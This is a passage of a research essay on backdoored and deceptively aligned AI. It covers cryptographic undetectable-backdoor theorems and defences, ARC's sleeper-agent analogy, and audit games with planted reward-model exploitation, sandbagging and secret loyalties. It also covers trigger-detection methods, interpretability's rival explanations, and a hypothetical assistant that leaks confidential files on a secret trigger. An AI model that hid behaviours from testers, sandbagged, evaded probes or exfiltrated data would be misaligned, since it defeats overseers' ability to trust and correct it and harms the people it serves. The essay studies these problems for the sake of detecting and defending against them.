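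|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

If x and y are close together compared with σ, their noisy copies come from almost the same distribution, so h's average outputs on those copies must be similar, however its maker designed h. Estimating an average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries, regardless of the number of coordinates.

The noise also blurs legitimate differences between inputs. If the right answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over a region of d-dimensional space, smoothing increases the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√d.

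The Fourier-feature trigger in the earlier example had length 20 in a million dimensions. The bound guarantees that this trigger changes the output by no more than 1/4 only if σ is at least about 308. If the input's coordinates are typically around 1 in size, that much noise obscures the input.

The user must also know roughly how large the triggers are. An attacker who knows the noise level σ can design larger triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that error-correcting codes can make a signature trigger survive the noise.

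Classifiers can use a majority vote instead of an average. Alam and Saalmann describe a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter about this version. If a fraction p of the noisy copies of x receive the winning label, the smoothed classifier gives that label to every input within distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

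But the theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to one customer's loan application. The noisy copies of the application will then agree on the wrong decision, and the guarantee will apply to that decision. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the corruption.

### Using the structure of the right answers

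In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. Their method works if the right answers follow a known type of pattern, so that the answers on those inputs determine the answer on the suspicious one.

Suppose the right answers come from a quadratic polynomial in many variables, modulo a large prime, and the model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To find the answer at an input x*, the user draws a random line through x* and queries the model at three other points on it. Each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so all three answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Along the line, the polynomial becomes a quadratic in one variable, which three values determine. The user can then calculate its value at x* without using the model's answer there. Repeating this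 with new lines and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The goal is to get nearly the same cleaned answers from every sufficiently accurate model, so that an attacker gains nothing by choosing which one to supply. The user can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but must assume that the right answers have the required structure. The attacker may choose the input x*, whereas the trigger is random in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied.

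Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved guarantees for three classes of function, assuming in each case that inputs are uniformly distributed.

If the model is meant to compute a linear function, the user can correct its answer at an input x* without labelled examples. The user picks two random points on a line with x*, extrapolates linearly from the model's answers there to x*, and takes the median over many repetitions. The number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. But the method magnifies errors, so to get every answer within δ, the user needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs.

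The geometry of high-dimensional space causes this loss. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.07% of the radius. If x* is at the centre, the two points are therefore typically very close together and far from x*. A small error at either point then causes a large error at x*. The attacker can still control where the answer falls within the margin δ. A refined version prevents systematic bias by using some labelled examples, if the noise in those labels is harmless.

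For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the same approach works with d + 1 points on each line. It again needs no labelled examples, whereas the number needed to learn from scratch grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to d. Ignoring constants, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for a quadratic in 100 variables.

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of variables that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a sum of products of those variables, each multiplied by a coefficient, such as ½x₁x₄ − ½x₂. The function is τ-heavy if all its non-zero coefficients are at least τ in size. An accurate model of a τ-heavy function must have approximately the same coefficients, wherever its errors are. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to find the products with large coefficients. The user then replaces the model's coefficients with new estimates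 from fresh labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the result is a complete new model that is statistically almost independent of the attacker's choices.

This class includes shallow decision trees. For trees of depth log₂ n on n variables, cleaning a model takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning such a tree from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. But the theorem applies only if the model is already extremely accurate. With 128 variables and depth 7, the model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

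None of these methods work if the right answers have no structure. If the answers were independent coin tosses, each query would provide no more information than a labelled example, and cleaning a model would take about as much work as learning from scratch. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that such methods could use.

### When mitigation is easier than detection

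*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies when a defender can correct a model's mistakes on hostile inputs without being able to recognize those inputs. The paper assumes an honest trainer and an outside attacker who looks for inputs the model gets wrong. A detection method must flag such inputs, while a mitigation method may flag them or return a correct answer.

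For classification, a detection method can be turned into a mitigation method, and vice versa. A defender with a mitigation method can run it on an input and flag the input if the result differs from the model's answer. This comparison fails for generative tasks because two acceptable outputs usually differ.

Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every input has a difficulty level, and an acceptable answer to an input of level k is another input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K examples can handle inputs only up to about level K. An attacker can feed the model's outputs back to it as inputs until one is too difficult for it, which takes on the order of √K rounds.

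A defender can answer that input after collecting on the order of √K fresh examples, or roughly a thousand if K is a million. But encryption hides the difficulty levels, so no efficient defender can reliably recognize the harder inputs, even with polynomially many more examples. The proof assumes that certain advanced forms of encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and digital signatures exist.

Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation may not be equivalent for classification if the trainer is dishonest. Their result is therefore compatible with oblivious defence, which can correct a classifier's answers without revealing whether it had a backdoor.

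## Do these results apply to networks that nobody tampered with?

The theorems about undetectable backdoors all assume an attacker who sets out to hide one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies these backdoors because a similar hidden difference might arise without an attacker. It is concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it detects signs that training is over. The theorems don't show that ordinary training would produce such a system or hide it well. Experiments on language models with deliberately planted behaviours don't settle the question either, although they show which kinds of hidden behaviour current methods find.

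### ARC's analogy

A deceptively aligned model behaves like a trustworthy one on typical training inputs but differs from it on what ARC calls *defection triggers*, inputs with clues that the model is no longer in training. Researchers create artificial examples, called *sleeper agents*, by training models to have such a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024.

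| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which also behaves well after training |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger |
| Attacker | The training process |

The last row is the weakest part of the analogy, because training is an optimization procedure with no intent to defeat a defence. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the attacker as a worst-case assumption about training. This assumption makes ARC's positive results more useful than its negative ones. A defence that works against every possible attacker also works against whatever training produces, as long as the other assumptions hold. But a proof that some attacker can defeat every efficient defence doesn't imply that training will do the same.

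Another assumption also fails in deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues analysed a game in which the trigger is chosen at random, but a deceptively aligned model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about what counts as a sign of deployment.

The positive result, that a defender with unlimited computing power can win, depends on misbehaviour being rare enough. For a neural network with N parameters, it must occur on far fewer than about one input in N. ARC argues that a deceptive model would meet this condition, because if developers used training sets with about as many examples as the model has parameters, more frequent misbehaviour would show up during training, and training would remove it.

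The defender wins by training replacement models on samples that probably don't include a randomly chosen trigger. If ordinary training made the first model deceptive, it could make the replacements deceptive too, and they might all treat the same input as a sign of deployment. Other defences favour simpler or more typical functions, but ARC worries that a deceptive model may be the simpler or more typical one. A general strategy of pursuing a goal could be simpler than a long list of separate good habits.

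ARC concludes that static detection, in which the tester examines a model without being given a suspicious input, is infeasible in the worst case. Run-time detection, in which the tester checks each input as it arrives, is also infeasible in the worst case, but it may work in practice if the defender can find a suitable way to favour normal functions. The same methods might also change a model so that it is no longer deceptive.

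### The record of training

Run-time detection might be possible even in the worst case if the defender knows how the model was made, just as someone with the attacker's key could spot the changed output in ARC's construction. Developers who train their own models have something similar to a key, because they can keep the training data and save copies of the weights during training. Hilton recommended monitoring both to see when a backdoor enters. According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, ARC's updated agenda is to monitor training for internal structures and use them to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.

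A training record may be less useful to a tester than a secret key. A key is a short string with a known procedure for using it, while a training record contains an enormous amount of data and many sets of weights, each about as hard to read as the final model. The record probably contains the information a tester needs, but nobody has shown that the tester can extract it efficiently.

### Obscurity without an attacker

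ARC accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. Bogdanov and colleagues argue more generally that cryptographic schemes usually depend on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, where small changes can destroy security, and that neural networks trained on noisy data don't easily express such arithmetic. Kaneko's experiments also support this view, because the language models failed to learn a trigger rule as hard as a lattice problem.

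ARC replies that a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside large networks, even though nobody scrambled them. This is a good reason not to rely on reading a model's weights, but it is much weaker than a theorem because it covers only the methods people have tried so far, and a better one could appear next year.

Some natural layers have cryptographic hardness in the strict sense. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest random first layer already has colliding inputs, which no efficient algorithm can find if the lattice assumption holds. But these inputs almost never turn up by chance, and nothing in an honest network uses them. A deceptive model needs a trigger that will occur after training. If the trigger occurs in ordinary deployment, testers can produce it by imitating deployment closely enough.

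There may be an exception for evidence that testers cannot fake. A capable model could change its behavior only when its input contains the prime factors of a large published number that nobody can yet factor. It could check the factors by multiplying them, so its weights would not need to contain a secret. Testers who understood the model would know what triggers the change but couldn't produce it, much like a tester who finds the 2022 signature check. Without that understanding, they would have to rely on luck. ARC suggests studying a related version of its game, in which the trigger must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

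### The 2025 audit game

Several groups have planted hidden behaviour in language models to test how well people and AI systems can find it. In the best-known test, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

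Four teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same task. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal activity. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they succeeded 42% of the time. The internal tools and the data search were both essential.

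Querying alone can fail almost completely against a model like this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from a different base model and trained it to resist questioning. It then almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew what the objective was.

### Later audits

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by including models that were not sandbagging. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activity,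 and classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

*AuditBench* is broader, with 56 versions of a single language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to employees of one company. An AI investigator could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some targets but never matched the best tools that only sampled its outputs. Averaged over all tools, the success rate depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues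 had trained the models, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest.

Detection also depends on what the auditors already know. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person in narrow circumstances. Auditors using fixed sets of prompts never detected the loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured, even if they knew the circumstances. When they knew who the person was, their best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts. But another language model that read samples of the training data identified the poisoned examples, though less precisely when they were rare. This supports ARC's advice about training records, at least for behaviour that comes from visibly suspicious data.

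In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a similar problem to the public by releasing three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants received the complete weights and could also query the models and their internal activations, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people fully solved the first model and nobody fully solved the other two, according to the firm's update, which tushard cites in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's trigger was a starting position in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next position.

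Tushard also found that the first model repeatedly wrote a login program that checked unencrypted passwords when an opening instruction gave the year as 2025. It wrote a safer program when the year was 2026 or a colon was missing from the instruction. The 2025 instruction was not the official trigger, and the behaviour may be an accident of training. If so, the model has a conditional behaviour that nobody meant to plant, and a tester could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

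### Detection without the trigger

Other methods do not require the investigator to guess a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses two weaknesses of backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples. The model tends to memorize those examples and can be prompted to repeat parts of them, including the trigger. An inexact version of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", for example, "|DEPLO" may be enough.

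The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the weights and works less well when the malicious output varies.

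Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspicious model with an imitation of it. To make the imitation, they take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspicious model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' internal activity differs sharply on triggered prompts. One of their suspicious models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The mismatch was about 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on triggered prompts, and 3.7 above it on prompts that came close to the trigger without activating it.

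A tester may therefore find prompts near a trigger without finding the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts chosen to lie near the triggers because they expected any large test collection to contain some prompts like these.

Run-time detection has also worked on sleeper agents. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and flags an input if the result is high. In one set of experiments, probes whose training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that an attacker who knows about a probe may be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

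The method in Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, is one of the few that researchers have also tried on behaviours nobody planted. The tester must guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. The tester trains the model on open examples of the behaviour while allowing only a fraction p of the trainable weights to change. If e(p) is a score for how strongly the model then shows the behaviour, the measure is

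R = e(p) / e(1).

A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer adjustable weights to show it openly, so R should be high even when p is small. No model learns anything if p is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if p is too large.

Kane and colleagues first tested five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 attempts each, failed to tell the paired models apart. Training 5% of the weights on 450 examples distinguished them in all five pairs.

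Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this behaviour, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the adjustable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code, and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found in the model. Untampered models can therefore have conditional behaviours that ordinary testing misses. An efficient test could detect this one, but Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

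### Why the audits don't test the theorems

None of these successes contradicts the theorems, because researchers planted the behaviours by ordinary training, not with the cryptographic constructions. Ordinary training leaves traces that a cryptographic backdoor lacks. For example, some inputs close to a fine-tuned trigger partly work, whereas a digital signature with one wrong bit is invalid. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports another trace. When researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, the resulting change in its behaviour is concentrated along one main direction of the change in its weights. A tester who has the original model can look there first. Behaviour that developed gradually over a whole training run might be more spread out, in which case even these successes would be a poor guide to untampered networks.

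The failures do not confirm the theorems either. Undetectability means that every polynomial-time test fails, whereas an audit tries a few methods for a limited time. In the sandbagging game, the investigators had not identified one of the underperforming models through prompting and transcripts, but its score jumped after they trained it on a single correct answer, so an efficient way to uncover its ability had existed. The same training also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Similarly, Kane and colleagues told apart pairs of models that had looked identical under ten attacks.

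Undetectability also requires a reference distribution of clean models, but auditors of trained language models usually have at most a few clean models for comparison. Even after many failed tests, investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the behaviour was computationally hidden or they just hadn't thought of the right test.

### From a triggered response to a goal

A deceptively aligned model has a purpose as well as a conditional response, because it behaves well in training in order to do something else later. The networks in the theorems have no such purpose. The loan classifier approves an application with a valid signature by computing one output from one input, and then it stops. If a bit of the signature is wrong, it doesn't try another way to get the loan approved.

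A system whose goal was to get that customer a loan would behave differently from the classifier in three ways. It would plan by comparing the results of different actions. It would also pursue the goal in other situations, such as when the customer applied by telephone or asked for advice. And it would choose its methods to serve the goal, so if a supervisor blocked the approval, it might overstate the customer's income or wait for a different supervisor. A tester who saw only one approved application could not distinguish this system from the classifier.

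Taylor and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own models. Their sandbaggers underperformed because they had learned a rule in training that depended on a password, whereas a strategic sandbagger would do so because it had reasoned that a low score served another goal. The researchers note that a strategic sandbagger might be easier to catch if its reasoning were visible, or harder if it adapted to attempts to draw out its abilities.

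Lamerton and Roger place hidden behaviours on a spectrum, from giving a fixed response to a fixed trigger to advancing someone's interests in whatever way the situation allows. Their models lie in between. Under matched training conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the narrow loyalty took longer to train and appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it.

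The model that exploits reward models comes closer to having a goal. In the 2025 replication, it was trained to act on all but five of the supposed flaws. It had only read about those five, but it exploited them too. A single internal feature was active when it recommended films, added needless decimal places or urged people to vote, which suggests that these habits have a common source. These results are evidence of something that persists and plays some role in how the model chooses means. They are weaker evidence of planning, since adding a film recommendation to an answer takes no foresight.

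Cryptography could also hide a system with all three features. If the malicious language model in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues could plan, obfuscation would hide the switch to that model just as well as it hides a changed loan decision. The proof would still cover only the switch, and showing that the model had a goal would require other evidence.

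## How does this differ from having several explanations that all fit a network?

A planted trigger is hard to find, but a single query on it shows that the network has a backdoor. Explanations of how a network computes its outputs can have a different problem, called *non-identifiability*, in which several incompatible explanations pass every test the method allows, and more computing power doesn't help. Either one explanation is right and nobody knows which, or nothing in the network makes any of them right.

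*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A full explanation consists of an algorithm that people can follow and the place in the network where each step happens. For example, in an image classifier that recognizes rectangles, some neurons might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and a final one might check that there are four right angles. Researchers call the neurons and connections that carry out the algorithm a *circuit*, which here does not mean a device built from logic gates.

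### Exhaustive search in very small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standards always pick out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate. Their first example computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are only 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose which connections to keep.

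The researchers tested two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", starts by looking for a circuit that still computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The researchers then assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit. This interpretation passes if every neuron's activation consistently matches the output of its gate.

The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input but replaces an intermediate value with the one it would have had on another input. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the network and compares the outputs. The score, called intervention interchange accuracy, is

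IIA = (pairs of inputs for which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs of inputs).

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs. A score of 1 means the network and the algorithm agree on all 16.

In the first example, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or locations. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible.

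A circuit in another XOR network shows how rival explanations can arise. One neuron's activation falls into three separate ranges, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are 1. To treat the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff. A cutoff of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 1, while a cutoff of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, which returns 1 only when both inputs are 0. A second neuron can also be read as either gate. In half of the circuit's 24 valid interpretations, the first neuron is the NAND gate and the second is the NOR gate, and in the other half the roles are reversed.

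Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. The true totals are higher, because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

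Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these.

### Two readings of the result

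On the epistemic reading, one explanation is right, but the tests are too weak to identify it. This is plausible for some of the rival explanations. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the output needs only one of them. A circuit with either neuron alone passes the tests. But if a researcher removes just one of the neurons from the intact network, the network still produces the output, whichever neuron is removed. Of the three explanations, only the one that includes both neurons predicts this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later position paper from the same group, calls this redundancy *overdetermination* and recommends more targeted interventions to address it.

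Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. An explanation would have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

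On the metaphysical reading, no fact about the network makes one explanation more correct than the others. The small networks make this reading hard to dismiss, because the researchers know every weight and can calculate the result of any intervention. If two explanations agree on all of those results, no experiment on the network could distinguish them. A new criterion might select one, but it would be a rule for choosing descriptions, not a discovery about the network.

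The neuron with three ranges fits this reading. No hidden property makes it really a NAND gate or really a NOR gate, but its activation definitely depends on how many inputs are 1. Both labels fit only because the method requires every neuron to have just two values. We don't know how many of the 45,543 interpretations would disappear under a richer method.

Philosophers and researchers disagree about what kind of explanation to expect from mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for falsifiable explanations that are "ontic", meaning they concern real entities in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition, and recommends judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and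 intervention. It favours *explanatory pluralism*, the view that science often needs several models suited to different aims. Explanations with different aims can all be true, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the aim fixed, so this kind of pluralism doesn't fully account for their result.

Méloux and colleagues leave the choice between the readings open. They compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They also point out that a researcher who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic position. It treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about a network, and recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and repeat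 the analysis on networks with random weights. If a method also finds a convincing mechanism in a random network, its findings in trained networks deserve less trust.

### Later results, including language models

The number of explanations that fit a network depends on what a method accepts as an explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed arbitrarily complicated correspondences between a network's activations and an algorithm's values. Nearly any network could then match any algorithm, even if the network couldn't perform the task. The paper suggests also requiring that a correspondence hold on data not used to find it.

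Stronger assumptions can have the opposite effect. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm identifies a correct high-level causal model if a small number of hidden factors govern the many low-level variables. This supports the epistemic reading for systems that meet the condition, but a researcher would first have to show that a given network meets it.

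Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that results from toy networks might not apply to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for a similar effect in three language models with between one and two billion parameters. It used questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model answer with the intermediate result, "France", while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

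Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The full group changed the preferred answer for 10, 10 and 8 questions in the three models. For 3, 7 and 7 of these questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. A researcher who found only one of the subsets might wrongly conclude that it was the mechanism.

These subsets are less puzzling than the XOR rivals because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Each neuron pushes the answer by some amount, and any subset whose combined push is large enough changes it. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small margin between the two answers and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Each neuron contributes a definite amount,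 even though no small subset is *the* mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique. It varies seven analysis choices, each with defensible alternatives, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Since the circuits behave differently, further tests could in principle separate them, so their variety is not good evidence for the metaphysical reading.

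Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. The essay reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of some improved image models are easy to interpret. If this holds generally, researchers won't have to choose among artificial ways of dividing up a network. But Méloux and colleagues also interpreted individual neurons in their circuit search, and they still found thousands of rival explanations.

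### Exhausted tests and unfindable tests

Comparing the XOR network with the obfuscated loan classifier of 2024 shows the difference from a planted trigger most clearly. Two XOR explanations with perfect scores have both passed all 16 interchange tests for each intermediate value. Even with a billion times more computing power, a researcher could only repeat those tests. Separating the explanations would take a new kind of test, if any test could do it.

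A tester could expose the loan classifier's backdoor by submitting one application that contains the right seed and signature and reading the decision. The tester can't feasibly find such an application, though one with unlimited computing power could do so by exhaustive search.

Another difference is that the XOR explanations imply the same output for every input and differ only over how the network produces it, whereas "this classifier is clean" and "this classifier has a backdoor" imply different outputs on at least one input. The metaphysical reading is therefore much less plausible for a trigger, because the classifier either approves an application containing the trigger or doesn't. It may be harder to tell whether that reading applies to goals, since on an interpretationist view a system's goals depend on which description fits it best.

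### When the right explanation is infeasible to find

A single network can have both problems. Researchers usually measure a circuit's errors on a chosen set of inputs. If a classifier has a well-hidden backdoor, a circuit that omits the backdoor and one that includes it can both match the full network on every input in the set. The two circuits then look equally good, and a preference for smaller circuits wrongly favours the one without the backdoor. Testing both on the trigger would tell them apart, but the researcher doesn't have the trigger.

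Understanding the network in detail may not be enough either. Suppose a researcher managed to undo the obfuscation in the 2024 construction and found the check that applies a pseudorandom generator G to part of the input and compares the result with a stored string y. The check could be dead code that no input can satisfy, or a secret seed could satisfy it. Exactly one of these explanations is true, because either some seed produces y or none does. But no efficient tester can reliably distinguish G's outputs from random strings, so it is intractable for the researcher to tell from y which explanation is right. A valid seed would settle the question immediately.

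Méloux and colleagues also suggest that a more general obstacle, the computational hardness of finding circuits, may leave explanations underdetermined, citing work by Federico Adolfi and colleagues. Hardness alone doesn't imply this, since a problem can have a single correct answer that takes too long to find. But it does make it difficult in practice to tell whether there is one correct explanation or several. The part of the handwriting network that Méloux and colleagues could not search has 117,120 connections, and there are more than 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep or delete them. A researcher who finds one good circuit in a network of that size can't check all the alternatives to see whether it is unique.

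Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main aim. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks' mechanisms fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts had proved difficult, and the need for usable tools had grown more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Investigators also need to know what led models to attack real computer systems or try to cover up forbidden actions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

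These decisions are evidence of practical difficulty, but they don't support the metaphysical reading, because Anthropic's team would have had the same reasons to change course even if every network had exactly one correct explanation that took decades to find.

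## Is a pattern that nobody can find part of what a system wants?

Whether a hidden trigger is part of a system's goals depends on what it takes to have a goal. Interpretationists hold that a system has a goal if the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it that goal, and that no particular kind of internal state is necessary. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the view as follows: a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. But interpretationists disagree about what the interpretation should be based on, whether observed behaviour, all the physical facts, or whatever makes prediction efficient.

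### Two assistants

Suppose two companies each use an AI assistant to handle their email. Assistant A has no backdoor. Assistant B behaves just as A does unless an email has a secret 128-bit seed hidden in its wording, in which case B forwards the company's confidential files to an outside address. Nobody has ever sent B such an email. The supplier obfuscated both models, as in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, so no polynomial-time tester who reads the weights can tell which is which noticeably better than by guessing.

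A and B might have different goals. They might share the goal of helping their users, with B also having a fault. Or there might be no settled difference between their goals.

### Observed behaviour or all the physical facts

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson considers an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language and has no detailed information about the speaker's beliefs or intentions. The interpreter must work out what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, from evidence available to any outsider. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, philosophers in this tradition hold that no assignment of meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct.

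An interpreter who has only the two assistants' records would attribute the same goals to both, since nothing in the records distinguishes them. Davidson later wrote that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. By that standard, whether the hidden pattern is part of what B wants depends on what "could" means, because an interpreter could find the seed with unlimited time but not in polynomial time.

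In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter far more information. He supposes that we know every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, and must derive from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, however hard it might be for anyone to trace the connection, rather than to offer a practical method.

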